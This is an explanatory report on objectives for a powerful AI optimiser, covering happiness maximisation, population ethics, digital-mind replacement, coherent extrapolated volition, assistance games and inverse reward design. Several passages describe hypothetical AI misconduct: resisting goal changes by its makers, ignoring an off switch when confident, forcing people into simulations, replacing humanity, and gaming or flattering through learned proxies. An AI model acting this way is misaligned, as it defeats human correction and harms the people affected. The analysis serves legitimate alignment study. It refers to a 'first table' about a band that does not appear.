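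Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue in *Biological welfare economics* that natural selection shaped emotions only to increase relative reproductive success, so people's reported happiness reveals little about whether a society is doing well. This is a good objection to using happiness as a sign of something else, such as health or sensible government. It is a weaker objection to hedonism, because hedonists value the feeling itself. They think a toothache is bad because it hurts, even if the pain evolved to protect teeth.

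### From smiling faces to hedonium

People have proposed happiness as a goal for AI for at least 25 years. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then use what these machines had learnt as the basic values of more powerful ones, which would be rewarded for human happiness and punished for unhappiness. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and act on the predictions.

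Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a superintelligent machine with these values might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard replied that this assumed an absurdly poor version of his idea, since any machine that powerful would recognise happiness better than people do and not mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could tell them apart, but worried that it might have learnt a different goal that fitted the same training examples, and greater intelligence would not correct this, any more than it would for Soares's opiate AI.

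Hibbard was right about the specific example, because designers could include pictures of smiles in the training data and label them as worthless. But they can only do this for mistakes they anticipate. Later work on image recognition supports Yudkowsky's general point. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a trained classifier would score highly, and found some that looked like static to people but that the classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The classifier recognised ordinary photographs well, but these errors appeared when someone optimised against it. A milder version of the problem affects systems trained on user approval, which can learn to flatter people.

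Perfect recognition of happiness would not be enough either. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm imagine a "golem genie" that is enormously powerful and follows its instructions literally. If told to maximise pleasure, it could rewire people's brains so that they enjoy whatever happens to them, or fill the universe with small digital minds that repeat one extremely pleasant experience. They point out that pleasure seems to come from particular brain circuits that add a pleasant quality to other experiences, so in principle it doesn't have to come from friendship, music or any other specific source.

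In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would press a lever again and again to receive a current. The rats may not have enjoyed it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting" a reward from "liking" it, and argues that such stimulation may often produce wanting without much liking. A machine that measured pleasure by how eagerly people sought something could therefore create a world of people who compulsively sought stimulation but felt hardly any pleasure.

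If the machine measured pleasure correctly, it might make hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the available resources. It would convert everything it could reach into hedonium if it were maximising total happiness, but it might need only one blissful mind if it were maximising the average, provided that nobody less happy was left.

Some hedonists would accept the first of these futures. They would reject the microscopic smiles and the joyless lever-pressing, since neither contains much pleasure, but they could say that a universe of real bliss only sounds horrible because we imagine it from outside. We picture boredom, squalor or loneliness, which those minds would not feel. This explains part of the reaction, but many people would still object to losing every friendship, discovery and work of art, even after accepting that nobody would miss them.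 And if the machine can count the pleasure of new minds, it may have reason to replace people with happier beings.

Even a convinced hedonist should hesitate to build hedonium, because nobody knows for certain which physical systems have experiences. If the machine were wrong about this, it could destroy everyone capable of happiness and fill the universe with things that feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers a compromise in which hedonium takes up nearly all of the accessible universe and people keep the Milky Way. Because a hundred billion other galaxies are available, this would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. A machine that literally maximised the sum would still reject the compromise, because it produces less than the maximum.

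### What people choose

Hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, and people may not always choose what is good for them. But if they knowingly give up happiness for other things, a machine that maximised their happiness would often have to override them.

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room, 1,000 adults in a representative American sample and 633 students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with six. In most versions of the survey, people said both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied. The two answers matched 83% of the time on average. The students' answers below exclude those who expected no difference in happiness.

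| Option A or option B | Same answer to both questions | Chose A but expected B to be happier | Chose B but expected A to be happier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 5% | 12% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 1% | 23% |
| Selective college or sociable college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 3% | 35% |

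The mismatches go in both directions about equally often for the apple and the orange, but mostly one way in the other rows. If they were only careless answers, they should split about equally in every row. Across the survey, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting happiness. A sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status helped to explain choices that predicted happiness did not explain. Predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of choices.

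The choices were hypothetical, but the same team also asked about a real and important one. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The students gave features such as prestige substantially different weight in these rankings than in their rankings by expected happiness.

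The 83% figure may overstate how much people value happiness. Someone who wants money for its own sake may also predict that being rich will make them happy, and would then give the same answer to both questions. In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) tried to avoid this by stating the level of happiness in the options. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of lives. In one pair, you either feel satisfied but don't have enough money to get by, or have enough money but don't feel satisfied. Other pairs set satisfaction, happiness or a sense that life is worthwhile against health, family, career or education.

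About 60% preferred the life with more happiness, counting all three kinds. The answer depended heavily on the alternative. Among British respondents, 77% chose satisfaction over career success and 61% to 66% chose it over income, family or education, but only 31% chose it over health. Preferences for health were weaker when the researchers described the lives in more detail. One of these descriptions compared Michael, who is healthy but grumpy and rates his happiness at 4 out of 10, with Justin, who has a chronic disease but is cheerful and rates his at 8.

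These percentages don't measure how much happiness is worth, because they depend on how large a difference each pair describes. If the difference in health had been small, presumably fewer respondents would have chosen the healthier life. Health is also hard to separate from happiness, and respondents may not have believed that Justin could be so cheerful while in moderate pain several times a day. People's choices also seem to depend on what they already have. In *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), 4,000 people traded happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people to choose healthy ones.

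### The experience machine

Philosophers have usually tested hedonism with a more extreme choice. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you might believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to spend their lives in the machine, and many philosophers took the refusal as a decisive objection to hedonism.

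Most people do refuse the machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's story to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that conflicted with the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

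People may also refuse because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that their present lives were simulations and that they could leave. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% wanted to stay in the simulation, and half wanted to stay even when their real life was that of a millionaire in Monaco. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, repeats the criticism and adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

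Wanting to keep one's present life is not always a bias. Basil Smith replies that people may reasonably want to keep their existing relationships, a point that *Experience machine experiments* takes up. De Brigard's samples were also small, and only 24 people answered the prison question.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other permanently. About 55% said the machine would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that someone who isn't a hedonist could give this answer, because they could think reality matters but so much extra pleasure matters more. He therefore told 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way, and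 73 of them chose reality. A hedonist should regard the two lives as equally good, but only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland's result is good evidence that most people value contact with reality, but it doesn't show that they value it much, since even a slight preference would decide between two otherwise equal lives. Weijers's result suggests that around half of people would give it up for a large enough gain in pleasure. The majority could also be mistaken about what is good for them, so none of these surveys refutes hedonism. The surveys do show that a machine that maximised happiness would probably put many people into simulations against their will.

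### Whether happiness scales are good enough to optimise

An optimiser needs a way to measure how happy people are, and the obvious one is to ask them. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. The Happier Lives Institute's *The measurement of wellbeing* (2019) distinguishes questions about how people feel at a particular time (experience) from questions that ask for a considered judgment of their lives (evaluation).

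A hedonist should prefer survey questions about felt happiness to questions about life satisfaction. But in both surveys by Benjamin and colleagues, answers about life satisfaction matched people's choices more closely. An optimiser that switched to life satisfaction might therefore make more popular decisions, but it would no longer be maximising happiness in the hedonist's sense.

Adding up the answers also requires the steps on the scale to be equal. Two people who both answer 5 have the same total as a pair who answer 2 and 8, but if each step doubled the amount of pleasure, the second pair would have about four times as much. We also don't know whether one person's 8 feels like another person's 8. Kimball and Willis think happiness data can provide useful information about what individuals want, but warn that it does not solve the problem of comparing one person's gains with another's.

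Maximising the sum in a population whose size can change also requires knowing which score is neutral, meaning the score at which pleasure and pain cancel out. Suppose the machine can create either two people who would answer 4 or one who would answer 7. Creating the two gives the larger sum if 0 is neutral (8 against 7), but creating the one does if 3 is neutral (4 against 2). Maximising the average does not require knowing the neutral score, because moving it changes every average by the same amount.

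A government can still use these scales to check whether a mental health programme helped, by comparing similar people before and after it, and small errors in the scale may not matter much. But a powerful optimiser would search for whatever raises people's answers most, which might be a drug, a change in what people compare themselves with, or a change in what they mean by "10".

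## Long-run population as the objective

Counting people is much easier than measuring their happiness. Two officials who count the same village should get the same answer without having to decide what makes a life go well. But an optimiser told to promote population could maximise just the number of people or life-years, or it could follow the total view, on which an extra person counts for more the better their life goes.

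Suppose it has to choose between three futures. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Future | Number of people | Welfare each | Total welfare | Total above a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and happy | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 750 billion |
| Large and drab | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 billion | −4,000 billion |
| Larger and miserable | 2 trillion | −10 | −20,000 billion | −30,000 billion |

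The miserable future scores highest on the bare count, the drab one on the total view, and the happy one on the average view. The happy future also scores highest on the critical-level view (last column), which subtracts a fixed threshold from each person's welfare before adding the results.

Hardly anyone defends population size alone as the objective, because an optimiser would then have no reason to prevent suffering unless it reduced numbers. Counting people instead of life-years would also favour short lives. Resources that support a million life-years could keep 12,500 people alive for 80 years each or a million people alive for one year each. Population size is at best a proxy for total welfare, and it can fail, as it seems to have done when early farmers became more numerous but less healthy.

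The other views have defenders. Sidgwick held the total view, and the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö is a prominent recent supporter. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson developed the critical-level view with Walter Bossert. The ecologist Garrett Hardin endorsed the average view in "The Tragedy of the Commons", though *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that moral philosophers tend to reject it.

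### The case for numbers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was much bigger, because the survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

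Making long-run population the objective gives weight to possible people, who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Nearly any large policy changes who will be born, so these people are hard to ignore, even though someone who never exists misses nothing. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) illustrates the problem with a choice about natural resources. Conserving them gives present people a welfare of 100 and future people 100. Using them up gives present people 110 and a different set of future people 50. Those worse-off future people can't complain that we harmed them, because they would not have existed if we had conserved. If conserving is still better, then the welfare of possible people matters. This doesn't prove that more good lives are better than fewer, though, since the two sets of future people could be equally large.

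In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could exist. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If a civilisation could run 10⁴² computer operations a second per star, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ a second, it could simulate 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. With only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

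Bostrom thinks safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers might seem like a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years. So lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

Bostrom counts lives, but his argument depends on those lives being worth living. He assumes that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could at least ensure this. That is plausible, but an optimiser that maximised only the number of lives would have no reason to make them worth living.

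Dean Spears and Michael Geruso also argue for a large population in *After the Spike* (2025), but on a more familiar scale. They expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink, because birth rates keep falling. If each generation were three quarters the size of the one before, 8 billion people would become about 450 million in ten generations. They think this would be a great loss, partly because larger populations make more discoveries that everyone shares, and partly because it is good for more people to live good lives. They want the population to stabilise without coercion, not to grow as large as possible.

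Economists usually measure growth per person, which leaves out any value in there being more people. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, recalculated growth using the total view. They write a country's welfare in a given year as *N* × *u*(*c*), where *N* is its population, *c* is consumption per person and *u*(*c*) is one person's welfare. In units of consumption, welfare then grows at this rate:

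*v* × (population growth) + (growth in consumption per person)

Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The calculation for the United States in 2006 starts with the $7.4 million that the Environmental Protection Agency uses as the value of preventing one death. Spread over 40 remaining years of life, this is $185,000 a year, or 4.87 times the average annual consumption of $38,000. A 1% larger population therefore counts as much as a rise of nearly 5% in everyone's consumption.

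Across 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, welfare measured this way grew by 6.2% a year on average, while consumption per person grew by 2.1%. Consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. Counting population moves Mexico from the 36th percentile of growth to the 88th and puts Japan at the 32nd.

The estimate of *v* is open to doubt. It comes from how much extra pay people want for taking a small risk of death, which is evidence of how much they value continuing to live, but Adhami and colleagues assume that a year of life added by a birth is worth just as much. They don't claim that the total view is correct, and they apply it only to people who were born or died in the period, not to "arbitrary expansions of population".

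Their main formula for a person's welfare is *u*(*c*) = 4.87 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption and equals 1 at the American level of 2006. If an optimiser can divide a fixed amount of consumption among as many people as it likes, total welfare is highest when *u*(*c*) = 1, which means about $790 a year for each person. That allows about 48 times as many people as the American level would, each with about a fifth of the welfare, so the total is nearly ten times as large. The formula seems reasonable for comparing Mexico with Japan, but an optimiser using it to maximise total welfare would make almost everyone extremely poor.

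### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. It holds that for any population with excellent lives, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The total view implies it because enough small amounts of welfare can exceed any fixed sum, so a trillion people at welfare 1 outrank ten billion at 80. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, borrows Parfit's description of such lives, which could contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh the agony, or consist of nothing better than assembly-line work, potatoes and Muzak.

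This conclusion is hard to avoid even without assuming the total view. If we add 990 billion people with a welfare of 0.1 to the small, happy future, without affecting anyone else, this doesn't seem to make things worse, since the new people have lives worth living and nobody loses. Total welfare is now 899 billion and the average is about 0.9. If we then change everyone's welfare to 1, the total rises to 1,000 billion, the average rises to 1 and inequality disappears, so this seems to be an improvement. The result is the large, drab future, which is better than the small, happy one if the addition made things no worse and the levelling made them better.

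On the average view, the addition makes things worse because it lowers average welfare. But this view also has unattractive consequences. If ten people are in agony, adding an eleventh who suffers slightly less counts as an improvement because it raises the average.

The critical-level view can reject the addition too, because the new people fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 5, adding 1,000 people at welfare 1 changes the total by −4,000, while adding 100 people at −20 changes it by −2,500. On this view, it is therefore better to create 100 people who suffer badly than 1,000 whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

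The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise in which extra people matter less as the population grows. He multiplies average welfare by 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, with one term per person and *k* between 0 and 1. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but not the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose *k* is 0.9 and there is one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people with a welfare of +1 each gives a value of about 92, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 gives about 94.

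Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead. Tännsjö suggests that many comfortable people today have lives only slightly better than neutral, in which case the drab future would be less grim than it sounds. Adhami and colleagues cite a 2021 article in which 29 philosophers and economists argued that the conclusion is no reason to reject the total view.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

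Even if we accept the Repugnant Conclusion, weaker principles still conflict. Arrhenius (2011) proves in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* that no ranking of populations can satisfy all five of the following conditions, each of which applies when other things are equal.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the equal population is better. |
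| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some number *n*, giving *n* people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off. |
| Non-Elitism | Lowering one top person's welfare slightly is at least as good as leaving things alone, if it raises enough worse-off people to that person's new level. |
| Weak Non-Sadism | For some number of people with some negative level of welfare, adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them. |
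| Weak Quality Addition | For some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones, adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good ones. |

The total view violates Weak Quality Addition. Ten billion excellent lives at welfare 80 add up to 800 billion. Ten billion terrible lives at −80 and two trillion barely good ones at 1 add up to 1,200 billion, so the future with the terrible lives is better on the total view. This remains possible however bad or numerous the terrible lives are, because enough extra barely good lives can always outweigh them. The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, since on those views adding enough barely good lives can be worse than adding a few terrible ones.

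The proof uses long chains of small trade-offs, each of which seems harmless. One way to block such a chain is to say that no number of barely good lives could be worth as much as some number of excellent ones. But then, somewhere between excellent and barely good, a tiny drop in quality would outweigh any increase in the number of lives, which is hard to believe. Later versions of the theorem, which cover risky choices, also rule out this response.

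Peter Eckersley has applied these results to AI. They don't make all views equally bad, since someone could reasonably find one of the five conditions less convincing than the others. But anyone who gives an optimiser a complete ranking of populations must give up at least one condition, and the optimiser may then steer towards the very cases in which that condition fails.

### What people think about population

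Public opinion doesn't clearly favour any of these views. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who preferred populations with more total welfare but also ones with a higher average. Participants made some judgments that philosophers treat as absurd, such as that adding suffering people to an already miserable world makes it better if this raises the average. When prompted to reflect, they preferred higher total welfare more strongly.

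Participants thought it was good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, contrary to the common philosophical claim that creating a happy person is morally neutral. The finding fits an earlier survey by Spears, who asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought the child's likely happiness and suffering were both morally relevant, and only 15% thought suffering alone was. But the total view also implies that a larger population with excellent lives is better than a smaller one with equally excellent lives, and only 46% of participants in another study by Spears thought so.

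People also gave more weight to suffering than to happiness. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the participants would create a new world only if it had at least about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. The Center campaigns for giving priority to suffering, so it has a stake in this result.

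The weight given to suffering can change whether a world seems to have improved. Caviola and colleagues describe a world that begins with 1 billion happy people and 1.5 billion unhappy ones, and later has 3 billion happy and 2 billion unhappy. If each happy life cancels one unhappy life, the balance rises from −0.5 billion to +1 billion. If it takes 100 happy lives to cancel one unhappy life, the balance falls from −149 billion to −197 billion.

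The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked Stijn Bruers to assess the survey. The survey found that people think creating a happy person is as good as creating an equally unhappy person is bad. Bruers has only weak confidence in this finding because he expects people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose. That dependence would be a serious problem for building an objective from survey answers, since a powerful optimiser would have options that no survey had described.

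### Digital minds

A powerful optimiser might have options other than human populations. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", artificial minds that could get far more welfare than people do from the same resources. Software is easy to copy, and running it might cost much less than feeding and housing a person. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours might experience a thousand years in one calendar year. Designers might also create pleasures more intense than a human brain can produce. Philosophers disagree about some of these routes, and Hong notes that not everyone thinks more subjective years would mean more welfare.

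Suppose an optimiser has 1,000 units of resources and can make three kinds of mind. The figures are invented.

| Kind of mind | Resources each | Number it can make | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 |
| Small digital mind | 0.001 | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Vast digital mind | 500 | 2 | 5 million | 10 million |

An optimiser that maximises the number of minds would make the small digital ones. One that maximises total welfare, average welfare or welfare above a critical level of 5 would make the vast ones. None of these objectives favours making humans. The total view need not lead to a huge population with lives barely worth living, because its result depends on which minds produce the most welfare per unit of resources. A critical level rules out the small minds but not the vast ones.

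### The argument for replacing humanity

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that we should accept this result and let artificial beings succeed us. It assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of our own, including consciousness, love and creativity. It also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out the worst features evolution gave us, such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and decline with age.

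Shiller then relies on the principle that when a fairly small sacrifice now would make the lives of later generations much better, we ought to make it, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparison with climate change, where most people think it wrong to benefit ourselves at a much greater cost to future generations, even though our choices affect who those generations are. If it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, he sees no good reason to deny that we should choose a better one for a small sacrifice. Since the resources that support humans could support better artificial lives, he concludes that we should eventually stop producing new humans.

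Replacement would not require anyone to die, because each human generation could be smaller than the last. Shiller rules out forcing people and leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or only a good thing. He replies to several objections. If some imperfections make life more meaningful, designers could include those. If we could perfect humans instead, they would still need more land and food than digital minds. If humans add valuable diversity, a few small communities of them would be enough.

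Shiller's argument doesn't need the total view, since artificial successors could also have a higher average welfare. It does depend on the harm to us being small. Many people care about their family, culture or species continuing, and would see its planned disappearance as a large loss even if they spent their last years in comfort. Shiller compares this attachment to biases in favour of one's own race or sex. The comparison seems hasty, because wanting something you love to continue doesn't require thinking that others matter less.

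Shiller accepts that someone could reasonably resist the argument by doubting whether we could ever know that artificial minds are conscious. But this doubt would not necessarily stop an optimiser. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that digital minds feel anything, but if they do, they get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. Their expected welfare is then ten times ours. An optimiser that maximised expected total welfare would replace all humans with digital minds, despite a 99% chance that the universe would then contain no welfare.

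### Hong's reply

Hong wants to resist replacement while still holding that only welfare has value. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. If swapping one human for these ten always makes the world better, we can repeat the swap until no humans are left. Every swap is an improvement under both the total and average views. It is also an improvement under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, because ten wonderful lives still add more value than losing one good life takes away.

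His alternative, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to groups that have less welfare. With humans and super-beneficiaries as the two groups, the value of the world is *g*(human welfare) + *g*(super-beneficiary welfare), where *g* rises more slowly as welfare increases. Once the super-beneficiaries have enormous welfare, giving them more adds so little value that it is better to keep the remaining humans.

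Humanity's share of resources depends on *g*. Suppose super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humans. If *g* is a square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources, or 0.01% if super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient. If *g* is a logarithm, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. Hong offers no independent reason to prefer one function over another, so his theory can justify almost any share.

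With the square root, his proposal is surprisingly close to Shiller's few small communities. A 0.1% share of the resources that now support 8 billion people would support 8 million. But 0.1% of the whole supercluster's resources would support about 10²⁰ people on Bostrom's more cautious estimate, more than ten billion times the present population.

The theory also needs to define what counts as a group. With the logarithm, if there were 99 different kinds of super-beneficiary, humans would get 1% instead of half. Dividing people into groups could also seem to create value. Hong imagines a society with a welfare of 1,000 that splits by slightly oppressing bald people, so that each half has about 500. With a square root, the value of the world rises from about 32 to 45. To avoid this, he says that populations containing different groups are incomparable, so adding a group makes the world neither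 better nor worse.

That solution weakens his defence of humanity. If someone replaced humans with an entirely new group, the result would be no worse under his theory. Hong replies that we can't really make each new super-beneficiary a member of its own group, since we would have to treat every group differently. But an optimiser that can design minds might be able to make each one a member of its own group.

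Hong makes his task hard by assuming that only welfare has value and that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. He doesn't think people who reject these assumptions are obviously wrong. They can object more simply that nobody has the right to replace people who want humanity to continue. Shiller respects that objection when he rules out force. An optimiser that maximised total welfare would respect people's wishes only when doing so increased the total.

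## People's own preferences as the objective

We could tell an optimiser to give people what they want instead of choosing a measure of welfare. Each person could then decide whether to live in an experience machine. Nobody would first have to settle whether hedonism is true or how many people there should be.

A good argument for this approach is that any list of goods we write down will be incomplete. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, compares human motivation to a sum with hundreds of terms. A machine given ten moral principles that matched the first ten terms would ignore the rest, and might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. A machine that served people's wishes would take account of whatever they cared about, including things the programmers had forgotten.

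Mistakes would also be easier to correct. A machine built to maximise happiness has a reason to resist its makers if they change their minds about that goal, because a machine with a different goal would produce less happiness. If its goal is instead to do what people want, then what it should do changes when they change their minds.

### What people would want if they knew more

The simplest version of the view uses the preferences people have now, but these are often based on mistaken beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

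Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone. The machine would work out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had developed further together. For example, Fred plans to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. So his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

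Yudkowsky lists three things that should make the machine less willing to act on such a prediction. "Spread" means the machine cannot tell what someone would want, "muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" means the person would struggle to recognise the predicted wish as their own. Agreement between people also matters, but a majority is not always enough, since a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

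It should also take less to stop the machine than to make it act. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify preventing people from destroying cheesecakes, but not pressuring everyone to eat them. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the machine should ask a programmer or shut down.

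Yudkowsky presents this procedure as a starting point. The machine would first determine what humanity wants it to become, which might be something else entirely or nothing at all. But somebody has to write the procedure for determining this, and Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable procedures might give different answers. His procedure also draws only on the wishes of people alive now, so possible future people would matter only as much as living people would want them to.

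A friend who overrides your wishes because they think a wiser version of you would agree is usually being bossy. Yudkowsky accepts this for humans, who predict each other badly and like to interfere. A machine might predict better, but people couldn't easily check its predictions about wiser selves they can't yet understand.

### Assistance games

The computer scientist Stuart Russell favours a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and learns from what they do. In 2016, he and his colleagues described this as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both score points according to the person's objective, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that only the person knows that objective. The robot starts with a probability for each possible objective and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

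Uncertainty about people's preferences can give a machine a reason to let them switch it off, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) explains. Suppose a machine thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to someone and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits and the person allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 6.

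This depends on the person judging well and the machine staying unsure. If the person makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time, waiting is still worth 5. But if the machine becomes 99% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting only 8.9, so it does better by ignoring the switch. In this example, the machine should defer only if the person's chance of error is lower than the chance it assigns to the action being bad. Ignoring the switch is dangerous if the machine's confidence is misplaced, which can happen when the true objective isn't among those it considers.

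For years researchers could solve only assistance games with a few possible objectives. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but houses have enough structure for the assistant to guess much of the plan from what the builder does. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) covers repeated games and gives efficient methods for both the person and the assistant to learn to play nearly as well as possible.

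Unlike the builder in Minecraft, most people don't have a finished plan for their lives. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), assistance games allow for doubt about which utility function someone has, but assume that they have one. A utility function gives every outcome a single score. Someone torn between a career and caring for a parent may have no such scores for the machine to discover, and even if they do, their behaviour may fit several objectives equally well.

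### Inverse reward design

People can also tell a machine what they want, but they usually have only familiar situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a rule for scoring what the robot does. She never thinks about lava, so her rule doesn't score it sensibly, and a robot that follows the rule literally may drive into the lava.

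Their solution is for the robot to treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice probably chose a rule that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, called the training environment. More precisely, if *w* is the true reward, the probability that she states a particular rule is proportional to

exp(*β* × average true reward, under *w*, of the behaviour the rule produces in training)

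where *β* is larger the better she is at choosing rules. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated rule to the probability of each possible true reward. If Alice secretly liked grass, she would probably have written a different rule, so that possibility becomes unlikely. But two possible rewards that differ only over lava predict the same choice of rule, because the training environment contains no lava. Her rule is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot's beliefs about it stay as they were.

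The band in the first table of this report faces the same problem. Suppose it asks a machine to maximise average happiness, but has thought only of idling, foraging and storing food. The columns for genes, happiness and population give these three options the same scores, so the request is equally good evidence for each column. If all three columns seemed equally likely before the request, they still do when the machine discovers the other options.

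| Option | Happiness score | Average of the three columns | Lowest of the three columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage and store food | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bank copies of one's genes | 2 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Bliss for a few | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Crowded settlement | 1 | 4.3 | 1 |

A machine that follows the request literally chooses bliss for a few. If it is instead uncertain about the objective and maximises the average score across the columns, it banks genes, which is hardly better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over possible rewards is the same as having one fixed reward, so uncertainty alone doesn't make a machine cautious. They add a rule that the machine should choose the option whose worst score is highest, which here is storing food.

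The rule needs a reference point. If we subtract 5 from every score for genes, the order within that column stays the same, but the lowest score is now −2 for storing food and 2 for banking genes, so the cautious machine banks genes. The researchers tried measuring rewards relative to the robot's starting position, to typical behaviour in training and to the other available routes. Typical behaviour in training worked best, though they expected the best reference point to vary between situations.

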